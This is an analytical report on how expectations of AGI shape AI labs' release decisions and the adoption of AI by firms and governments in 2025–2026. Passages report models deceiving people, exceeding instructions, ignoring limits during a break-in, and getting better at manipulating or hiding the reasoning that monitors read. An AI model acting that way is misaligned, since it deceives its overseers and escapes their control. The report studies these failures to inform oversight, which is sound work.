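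He describes two main ways to train for alignment, each with a weakness. Companies can reward a model for behaving well, but it may behave badly in situations the rewards didn't cover. In the July incident, for example, OpenAI's agents refrained from manipulating people but ignored other limits. Companies can also try to build on good behaviour the model learned from its pretraining data. But if they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts to fit whatever achieves the goal.

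Since no theory predicts how a model will behave in a new situation, researchers have to check. OpenAI relies mainly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. The company tries not to reward or punish what the model writes there, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide anything. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable for three reasons:

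- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down.

Pachocki still doesn't call for an immediate stop. He thinks companies need better models for defence, and OpenAI aims its research at recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. This is close to the argument that a careful company has to lead. But he doesn't think greatly accelerating AI research is right for the field as a whole. He wants mandatory safety standards for continued development, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns become common until those standards exist.

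The man running research at OpenAI warned that no lab is ready to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, but he gave no date or test result at which a company should slow down, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had ignored his warning. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that on the day of the warning, OpenAI also published its figures on how much AI was speeding up its research. Curi and colleagues quote Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who said technology companies had a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

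These are good reasons to judge OpenAI by what it does. But Pachocki's account of the weaknesses in its monitoring deserves weight, because it gave customers and regulators a reason to distrust a product that had been on sale for three days. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, takes Pachocki's essay to mean that companies can choose which abilities AI gains, and have so far mostly chosen those that lead to recursive self-improvement. As an example, Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research, but prioritises automating AI and alignment research because they are more urgent.

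### A cancelled model and two ignored warnings

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

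Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, gave the reasons, which Jackson (2026) relays in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly when OpenAI tested its alignment, because it deceived people more than earlier models did and was more inclined to exceed its instructions to finish a task. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

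Of these decisions, this is the clearest case of a company giving up a product for safety. It may have been expensive, since OpenAI's annualised revenue didn't grow in October or November, when the model would have been on sale, but that could have other causes.

The next day *The New York Times* reported a case in which OpenAI had chosen speed instead. According to the account in Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the July incident because they were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

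This is the most direct evidence that a release date took precedence over a specific safety concern. OpenAI's later testing also supports the two employees. The company concluded that the safeguards it was already using on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI could probably have avoided the incident with some more time and compute, without new research.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took every safety report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns and acted on flaws that outside researchers reported. He also said it needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). In the same article, Joshua Saxe of the security company Abundant Security said OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a lab that had grown extremely fast in four years and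 cared more about beating competitors than strengthening its own systems.

Some of these problems are older than the current race. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The belief that AGI was a year or two away can't have caused those earlier lapses, though it may have made them harder to fix.

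On the day of the *Times* report, Altman cited safety as his reason for delaying OpenAI's stock market listing. A private company has fewer shareholders to satisfy each quarter, so the delay could make it easier to hold a model back. But Basu notes that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Those investors want growth too. Safety aside, OpenAI's heavy losses would have made this a difficult time to sell shares to the public.

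### A resignation and a warning to investors

On 8 September, two days after Pachocki's essay appeared, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the company because he didn't want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, in a post that Curi and colleagues quote. He accused both of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Parekh (2026), in *OpenAI’s ‘Alien Mind’ Essay, & Asimov’s Three Laws*, relays a report that Coxon was leaving the AI industry and thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

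Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. He stayed at the company anyway. The two had similar fears and information, but made opposite decisions because they disagreed about whether working there made the outcome better or worse.

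Resignations are an uncertain guide to what a company's employees think, because the most worried are more likely to leave, and those who remain are less worried on average. Daniel Kokotajlo told *Fortune* in 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. Departures like these may also make a company's later decisions less cautious if they weaken its safety work.

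Anthropic also warned investors in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. American securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and lawyers tend to include anything that might later lead to a lawsuit, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. However, Amodei's own estimates of the danger suggest that they mean it.

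On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the statement and also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay twelve days after the statement, but it is unclear whether the criticism influenced that decision.

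### Comparing the decisions

| Decision | What led to it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moves releases up, January 2025 | A rival's new model | Release dates |
| OpenAI gives testers only days, April 2025 | A planned launch | Time for testing |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Concern that rivals would carry on | A rule about development |
| OpenAI turns down its employees' request, 2026 | A planned launch | Nothing, and testing went ahead |
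| OpenAI slows work on Astra, August 2026 | The July incident and Astra's test results | Training, internal use and the release date |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on alignment tests | The release |

In all six cases, the company made the decision itself, kept selling its existing models, and had leaders who expected AGI soon, whether it was speeding up or slowing down. The immediate causes differed. OpenAI and Anthropic favoured speed when they were thinking about a rival or a launch date, while OpenAI slowed down after its models did something alarming, in a test or outside one. Anthropic's delay in November is a partial exception, since Amodei named no incident.

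The more cautious decisions also came later. This may be because companies become more careful as AGI gets closer, or only because their models became dangerous enough in the summer of 2026 to frighten them.

No one can tell from these cases how often companies put speed first, because outsiders hear about only some decisions. Suppose companies face 100 such conflicts and choose safety in 80 of them. If the public learns about one in four of the rushed decisions, through leaks, but only one in twenty of the careful ones, it will hear about five rushed decisions and four careful ones. Companies would then seem to put speed first more than half the time, when the true figure is 20%. The public could just as easily underestimate how often companies put speed first, since companies announce their delays and have good reason to keep quiet about warnings they ignored.

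## How do expectations of AGI change what employers and governments adopt?

A released model has little effect until employers and public bodies use it, and they have their own beliefs about when AGI will arrive. An employer who expects much better AI in two years may reorganise now to prepare, or may buy nothing until it exists. Both responses are reasonable, and a firm can do both by freezing hiring while it waits for a better system.

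### Waiting for a better system

In a 1976 essay reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983), the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that firms that seem irrationally slow to adopt a new technology may be acting sensibly, because they expect it to improve.

Suppose a firm plans four years ahead (the numbers are invented). Today's AI system would cost $1 million to install, mostly to connect it to the firm's records and retrain staff, and would save $500,000 a year. The firm expects that a new system will be available in a year, which will cost the same to install and save $900,000 a year.

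| Plan | Savings over four years | Cost of installation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now and keep the system | $2.0 million | $1 million | $1.0 million |
| Buy now and replace it after a year | $3.2 million | $2 million | $1.2 million |
| Wait a year, then buy | $2.7 million | $1 million | $1.7 million |

The firm does best by waiting, even though today's system would pay for itself. If it expected no improvement, it would earn $1 million by buying now and only $0.5 million by waiting. A firm that isn't sure should wait only if it thinks the better system has more than a 50% chance of arriving on time, assuming it would buy today's system a year late if the better one didn't arrive. Two firms with the same needs and budget could therefore decide differently because one expects faster progress.

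The case for waiting is weaker when installation is cheap. If installation cost $200,000 instead of $1 million, the firm would earn $2.8 million by buying now and replacing the system later, and $2.5 million by waiting. The case is also weaker if experience with today's system makes the next one cheaper to install. If that experience halved the original $1 million cost, the firm would earn the same whether it bought now or waited.

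An AI company that promises AGI within two years gives its customers a reason to put off big projects built around today's models. Subscriptions reduce this incentive to wait, since a subscriber can usually move to a newer model without paying for a new installation.

Some evidence suggests that firms think like this. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, modelled firms that expect the best current technology to improve, tested the model's predictions, and found support for Rosenberg's argument.

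Evidence about AI is less direct. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives near the end of 2025. Those whose firms had not invested in AI often gave immature technology or uncertain capabilities as the reason. This fits Rosenberg's argument, but executives who think today's AI is poor may not expect next year's to be better.

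Firms' spending fits the argument better. Subscriptions, services and training took 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at firms with 500 or more employees. The median small firm planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median large one $300,000. Firms mostly rent AI, which makes sense if they expect it to be outdated soon, but renting is also the easiest way to start.

High expectations can encourage adoption as well as delay it. Baslandze and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Menkhoff, who found that firms became more likely to adopt AI after learning how much it could raise productivity.

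### How much AI firms have adopted

Estimates of the share of firms that have adopted AI range from 10% to almost 90%, largely because researchers ask different questions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), written for the consultancy McKinsey, surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studied the annual reports of large listed American companies.

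| Who measured it, and when | What counted as adoption | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, October 2025 | Use in "the production of goods and services" in the past two weeks | 10% |
| US Census Bureau, April 2026 | Use "in any of its business functions" in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, 2025 reports | Use in production, or deep integration into the business | 21% |
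| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | Use of anything on a list that ran from text generation to robotics | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May and June 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function | nearly 90% |

The Census Bureau's figure almost doubled in six months, but most of the rise came when the bureau changed its question in November 2025. By December the figure was already about 18%. Under the old question it had risen by only four percentage points in the previous year.

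To separate serious use of AI from hype, Yu and colleagues collected the reports that 510 companies filed with the US securities regulator between 2016 and 2025. They extracted the paragraphs about AI and had a language model score each company from 1 to 5. A company scored 1 if it gave no evidence of using AI, 4 if it used AI in production and expected financial results, and 5 if AI was central to its strategy and performance. In 2025, 18% of companies scored 1, 10% scored 4 and 11% scored 5. Only 5% had scored 4 or 5 in 2022. Technology companies made up about two-thirds of those scoring 5.

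American law forbids materially false statements in these reports, so they are more trustworthy than press releases. But a company can choose how much to write about AI, and one that uses it heavily without mentioning it would get a low score.

Among these companies, profit margins followed a "J-curve", first lower and then higher as adoption deepened. The pattern doesn't prove that AI caused either change. If it did, the early dip would strengthen the case for waiting, because a firm that expects to replace its system soon might see its profits fall and never reach the gains.

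Firms may also hold back because they don't yet know what could go wrong. Yu and colleagues describe work by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman, who find that gradual adoption is best when a new technology carries unknown risks, because society can learn from early users before everyone depends on it. In their model, adoption should be slower when the technology is improving faster and could do more damage. By that reasoning, someone who expects AGI soon should want slower adoption.

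### Hiring freezes and layoffs made in advance

Rosenberg's argument also applies to hiring. An employer who expects AI to take over a job next year has a reason not to hire anyone new for it. Suppose a trainee costs $40,000 more than they produce in the first year and then brings in $30,000 a year more than they cost. Over four years the firm gains $50,000, but if AI takes over the work after two years, the firm loses $10,000. The same expectation alone gives the employer no reason to dismiss the person doing the job today, because that employee still brings in more than they cost until AI takes over.

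Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British executives who expected AI to reduce their workforce how it would happen. They expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people.

Firms that dismiss people early need some other motive, such as freeing money for AI or reorganising before the new systems arrive. Amazon is the best-known case. In 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that AI agents would let the company shrink its corporate workforce within the next few years, according to *CEOs Look to AI to Replace Workers*. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon laid off 14,000 middle managers in October as it prepared for more advanced AI. Linking layoffs to AI was unusual at the time. In a Goldman Sachs survey of its bankers that month, they reported that only 11% of their clients were doing so, though the figure was 31% in technology, media and communications.

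Several later surveys asked directly about jobs. The most striking result is in the Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026). The consultancies Mercer and KPMG also surveyed chief executives. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports Mercer's results, and Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports KPMG's.

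| Survey | Who answered | What they answered |
|---|---|---|
| Return on AI Institute | 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries | Nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of AI; 2% had made large job cuts tied to AI in actual use |
| Mercer | Nearly 12,000 executives, personnel managers, investors and employees | 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to cause at least some job cuts within two years |
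| KPMG | Chief executives of large American companies | 9% planned to reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI; 55% expected AI to increase hiring |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Almost 6,000 executives in four countries | More than 90% saw no effect on jobs in the past three years; on average they expected a 0.7% cut in the next three |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 734 American finance executives | AI would lower employment by less than 0.4% in 2026 |

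The 99% and 9% figures are compatible. Mercer asked about any job cuts over two years, while KPMG asked about plans to shrink the workforce within one year. A company could cut a few jobs and still grow overall.

The Return on AI Institute's 90% is harder to reconcile with the results of Yotzov and colleagues, who offered five answers ranging from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%. If nearly every firm had held back hiring because of AI, more than one in ten should have reported an effect on jobs. Perhaps executives don't count a hiring freeze made in advance as an effect of AI, or the institute reached different kinds of firms. But the institute also sells advice on measuring AI's value, and its announcement doesn't give the question's wording or explain how it found respondents. The announcement also compares hiring freezes of any size with only "large" job cuts,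 which exaggerates the gap between the two.

Yotzov and colleagues used panels run by central banks and a university. In America and Britain, they recruited executives by telephone to confirm their identities, and did not pay them to take part. They warn that impostors can make up more than 80% of the supposed executives in paid online surveys. Their results are a better guide to the typical firm than the institute's survey, which is reasonable evidence that anticipatory freezes happen but poor evidence of how common they are.

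Baslandze and colleagues found that large firms expected AI to cut their employment by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller ones expected slight growth. Executives chose among seven answers, from an increase of more than 10% to a decrease of more than 10%. Weighted to represent the American economy, their answers imply about 500,000 fewer jobs, with a margin of error of roughly 240,000. Fortune (2026) reported that employers had attributed about 55,000 layoffs to AI in 2025. John Graham, one of the researchers, told the magazine that AI was "not really showing up yet in revenue".

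Fortune's *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (2026) describes a survey of 350 executives by the research firm Gartner. Of those piloting AI, 80% had cut staff, whether or not it was generating returns.

Employers have also tended to expect more job cuts than they made. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. A year later, Tinkoff and colleagues found that only 14% reported a reduction, while 39% expected one in the year ahead. The pattern also held among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who took part can't explain it.

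Small average effects can hide large ones for some groups. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024. This is consistent with firms hiring fewer beginners, although AI isn't the only possible cause.

Executives may also describe ordinary cuts as preparation for AI. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, reports that in a survey of 1,000 hiring managers by the job-search site Resume.org, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money troubles. The executives who made these forecasts in the four-country survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all.

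Cutting jobs before AI arrives can make it less useful when it does. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analysed layoff announcements and millions of employees' reviews of their jobs. They found that layoffs made employees more hostile to AI, and that employees' attitude to AI was one of the best predictors of whether a firm that used it became more productive.

Abdel-Fattah (2026), in *Fired by AI, Rehired by Reality*, writes that since mid-2025 a growing number of organisations that had automated aggressively have been reconsidering. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Klarna misjudged a system it was already using, and a firm that cuts staff in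 expectation of AI that doesn't exist yet has even less evidence to base the decision on.

A hiring freeze is usually easier to reverse than a layoff, since the firm keeps the people who know how to do the work. But if AGI comes later than expected, a firm that has frozen hiring and put off buying AI will have too few people and no system to make up for the shortage.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

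Governments compare themselves with rival states, so they are less willing to wait. *Winning the Race*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, treated slow adoption by large organisations as a main obstacle to benefiting from AI. It called for wider use of AI across federal agencies and the armed forces.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, cited that plan on 9 January 2026 when he ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. He wrote in his memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

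Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk and didn't define "imperfect alignment". He did give detailed orders:

- The department should be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this ability becomes a primary criterion in choosing suppliers.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. Hegseth counted testing and certification rules among the possible barriers.
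- Officials will decide the future funding of AI projects mainly by how much people use them and how much they help missions.
- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

Thirty days is a short time to find out what a new model can do, as GPT-4's testers had learned. Basing funding partly on how much people use a project also gives managers a reason to increase use even where it doesn't help.

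However, the memo deals sensibly with the waiting problem. Hegseth told programme managers to build systems from parts they can replace separately, so a new model doesn't require a new system. This is like cutting the installation cost in the earlier example from $1 million to $200,000, which makes buying now the better choice.

Hegseth didn't mention AGI. He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future", which suggests a contest with no clear end. Cutting corners makes most sense when one side can win outright and soon. In a long contest, an army that relies on faulty AI has years to suffer the consequences. Annett and Giordano report that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, believed the department had historically used too little AI and needed to integrate it quickly.

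### The argument that China will not pause

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made the case for a decisive lead more openly. In June 2026 he said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). At an event in September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026) adds that President Trump had given similar warnings to people who wanted to slow AI development. A week after the event, Bessent told Congress that Anthropic's Mythos model was a step towards AGI (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

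If losing the lead would be that bad, and China would carry on during an American pause, then America shouldn't pause. But this argument is much stronger against an open-ended halt than against a short delay for testing, because a country eight months ahead that paused for two would still be six months ahead.

China's progress also partly depends on America's. Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms distil closed American models, meaning they train their own models on the American models' answers. The more they rely on this, the more they would slow down if American companies stopped releasing better models. An American pause wouldn't stop them, though, because they could still do their own research.

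Whether China would slow down if America did depends partly on trust. If it would, the two countries face a coordination game, and talks could help. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). By November the two governments had set up a dialogue where they could share methods of testing advanced models and report serious incidents to each other. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), neither side committed to slowing down. The talks show that the two rivals can cooperate on safety, but they don't show that either would accept a pause.

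Bessent's argument is mainly about who builds the best AI. Even if he is right about the race, it supports wider adoption only where using AI adds to America's lead, as it might in the armed forces, or where sales pay for development. He proposed to Congress that America produce more open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Chinese companies could download them too, so this would do more for America's share of the world's AI use than for its technical lead.

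### Access comes faster than use

Governments can give people access to AI quickly. Hegseth's strategy included giving three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, which uses AI to direct people to federal services. Basu reports that on the same day Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" and hosted AI companies as they signed a voluntary safety accord.

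Changing how an organisation works takes much longer. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's profits, about the same as a year earlier. Among organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40% were using AI agents at scale in at least one part of the business, up from 27%. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that the main limit is increasingly how much change an organisation can absorb.

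Individuals have adopted AI faster, but very unevenly. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and AI had spread faster than the personal computer did, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). More than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

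The AI Action Plan described health care, a common example of slow adoption, as especially slow and blamed distrust of the technology, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Even if a model does well in an exam, hospital staff have to check it on their own patients, connect it to their records and agree who is responsible for its mistakes before it can safely advise on treatment. But health care isn't slow at everything. Health-care respondents to McKinsey's survey, though there were only 47 of them, were among the most likely to say that their organisations had used AI to build software instead of buying it.

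Long delays between capability and use give governments and employers a good reason to start preparing before AGI arrives. They also weaken the case for skipping tests. If a hospital needs three years to build an AI system into its work, three months of testing beforehand makes the process only about 8% longer. The Pentagon's situation differs once its systems are in place, because it wants to keep replacing the model inside them. If a better model came out every three months and each needed three months of testing, the armed forces would always be one model behind. That could matter against an equally well-equipped enemy, but it is a far shorter delay than the "months or years" that Hegseth complained about.

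## Do beliefs about AGI cause wide deployment or only justify it?

When companies and governments push AI into wide use, they often say that AGI is close. They may believe it and act on it. They may say it because it attracts investors and holds off regulators. Or the belief may hardly matter, because companies that compete for customers would release and adopt AI quickly anyway. All of this can be true of one company at once, but the three explanations lead us to expect different things:

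| | Leaders act on a sincere belief | AGI is mainly a sales story | Ordinary competition is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| What executives write in private | Much the same about AGI as in public | Doubts that they leave out in public | Mostly rivals, revenue and costs |
| What they do when the belief is expensive | Sometimes give up profit | Follow the profit | Follow the profit |
| What people who doubt AGI is near do | Invest and deploy less | Repeat the story if it pays | Deploy about as fast |

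### Costly action

An action is good evidence of a belief only if people without the belief would be unlikely to do the same. Resigning over AGI can be better evidence than talking about it, because resigning can cost a lot of money. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. His refusal is hard to explain as marketing, because he expected it to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth.

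Even Salvaggio (2025), a critic of AGI claims, found the people who worry about AGI sincere. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio compared a conference on AGI's dangers to "a church service for someone else's faith". But people who resign or go to conferences don't decide what a company releases.

Delays are better evidence about the people who do decide, though companies can also delay a product to protect their reputation. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's leaders are sincere. Sincere leaders would cancel a worrying model 60% of the time, and insincere ones 30% of the time. After a cancellation, the outsider should raise the chance of sincerity from 50% to 67%, which is still far from certain. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is this kind of evidence. It also shows that leaders were worried about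 one model, which is different from believing that AGI is two years away.

Anthropic's spending commitments of $895.4 billion are good evidence that its leaders expect AI to become either much better or much more widely used, but the company doesn't need AGI to justify them. If its revenue growth fell from 47% to 10% a quarter, its total revenue would still match the commitments in a little under five years. By then its annual revenue would be nearly $400 billion, and it is hard to see how it could reach that without either change.

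### AGI as a sales story

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argues that the promise of AGI sustains investment in chips and data centres, which helps the few companies that already control them. The promise also makes AI seem inevitable, because if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. This gives governments an excuse to do little about the AI that people already use. The institute sees a precedent in the 1980s, when the American government spent $1 billion on an ambitious AI programme, partly out of fear of Japan, and failed to meet its own goals.

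Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a vague term and "a means to avoid accountability". They connect it to Stargate, a data-centre project announced at the White House in January 2025, and to a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed that year. If talk of AGI was meant to prevent state regulation, it failed when the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

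Other critics worry that the expectation of AGI diverts attention and money from other problems. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, warns that policymakers may put off problems such as climate change in the hope that AGI will solve them. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, adds that the damage doesn't depend on whether the technology arrives, because governments will already have moved money away from clean energy and education. Milton Mueller (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* article *Artificial General Intelligence*, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance.

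The essay *AGI Hype* argues that a company that cares only about profit should steer lawmakers towards AGI. If AGI arrives, it is unclear how any rules written today would affect the industry. If it doesn't, rules about AGI would not restrict the products that companies actually sell, whereas rules about copyright or transparent algorithms would.

The essay's argument is weak where it assumes that rules about AGI would cost companies nothing if AGI never came. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for new frontier models, which would cost companies money whether or not anyone called the models AGI. The essay also concedes that outsiders can analyse companies' incentives but can't prove their intentions.

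Later events have undercut some of the critics' factual claims. Donovan described language models in December 2025 as "bad at math", and nine months later AI had proved a Millennium Prize problem. This makes it harder to call AGI a myth, but it doesn't refute the argument about who benefits, because sellers can also profit from true claims.

Lazar and Pascal answer the charge of distraction better. Even if AGI is a long way off, companies are openly trying to build it, and the public may lose its chance to influence them if it waits. A commenter on *AGI Hype* also pointed out that many of AI's current harms work in similar ways to the ones people fear from AGI, so the same rules might reduce both.

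The critics' argument is hardest to test against companies' warnings about AI. A company interested only in money might be expected to avoid telling people that its product could kill them, but the AI Now Institute argues that such warnings are also good advertising because they make AI seem all-powerful. That may be right, but if promises and warnings both count as marketing, nothing a company says in public could count against the critics' argument.

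### What executives wrote in private

Private messages are more useful, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made many of them public. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. In 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The documents are still some of the best evidence of why people funded OpenAI's work.

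In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft for computing power worth about $300 million at list prices, to train AI to play the video game *Dota 2*. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) quotes the discussion that followed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told colleagues that Musk felt OpenAI was on the verge of "big AGI breakthroughs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no sign of a breakthrough. Another executive's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon and invent something important there, but Microsoft still turned the request down.

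Two years later Microsoft invested $1 billion. In the announcement, Altman said that creating AGI would be the most important technological development in human history. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had written in a private email that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into how far ahead Google was in training models. GeekWire reports that Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had also found OpenAI's work on language models more promising than the alternatives.

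Microsoft heard that AGI was near but didn't invest until it was afraid of Google and saw a technical approach it liked. This fits ordinary competition much better than a sincere belief in AGI or a successful sales pitch. But Microsoft is only one investor, and betting on language models in 2019 did require some faith in what they would become.

The documents also show how an investor's money can affect what a company sells. Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, testified that in 2022 Altman told her the company had to reach its goal of $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response. After ChatGPT came out, Nadella asked when it would have a paid version and told Altman that "sooner is best".

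OpenAI needed Microsoft's money because it was trying to build AGI, so its beliefs about AGI helped create the commercial pressure to deploy widely. If its founders had expected AGI in 2080, they might never have needed an investor that set revenue targets.

Individual motives are just as mixed. In *Musk vs. Altman*, Roytburg (2026) quotes private notes from 2017 in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" She also quotes a text that Musk sent Altman in February 2023, apologising for hurting him but adding that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Musk started a rival AI company that year. Neither quotation rules out the other motive, because a person can want a billion dollars and also believe that AGI will change the world. GeekWire notes that the latest documents it studied were exhibits chosen to support Musk's case, so they may make OpenAI look greedier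 than the full record would.

### Wide use without the belief

Most firms that use AI don't seem to expect AGI soon. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, most of them at firms that used AI, and found that on average they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over three years. Anyone who expected AGI within that time would surely have given a much higher figure. These firms have ordinary reasons for using AI, such as saving time on routine work.

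However, the products they use exist because other people expected far larger gains. If every investor had expected gains of only 1.4%, AI companies could not have raised enough to build today's models, and there would be less to adopt. The belief may therefore matter a great deal for development but very little for adoption.

In August 2025 China's government set targets for AI Plus, a programme to use AI in industry, consumption and public services. AI agents, smart devices and similar applications should reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Chinese officials talk much less about AGI than American AI companies do, so a government can evidently want wide deployment within five years without a deadline for AGI. Hegseth's orders to the American military support this conclusion, since they didn't mention AGI either.

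The comparison has problems. A target isn't the same as actual use, and officials who say little about AGI may still believe in it. American limits on chip exports also give China a reason to spread the AI it has rather than train ever larger models. *Artificially incautious*, a 2025 article, describes both Western and Chinese firms as speeding up their pursuit of AGI. China is therefore decent evidence that a push for adoption doesn't require belief in near-term AGI, but it doesn't show how fast companies would develop AI without that belief.

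A sudden event could help show whether beliefs cause deployment if it changed what people expected from AI without changing the market. DeepSeek's model in January 2025 changed both, so either change could explain why Altman promised earlier releases.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes it easier to separate the effect of beliefs from that of competition. OpenAI's rivals didn't become any less threatening that month, yet OpenAI slowed some of its training, so something other than competition for customers must have prompted the decision. Its leaders had learned that their models were more dangerous than they had thought, but they also had new reasons to fear lawsuits and regulation, so it isn't certain that the change in their beliefs caused the slowdown.

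### Why it is so hard to establish cause

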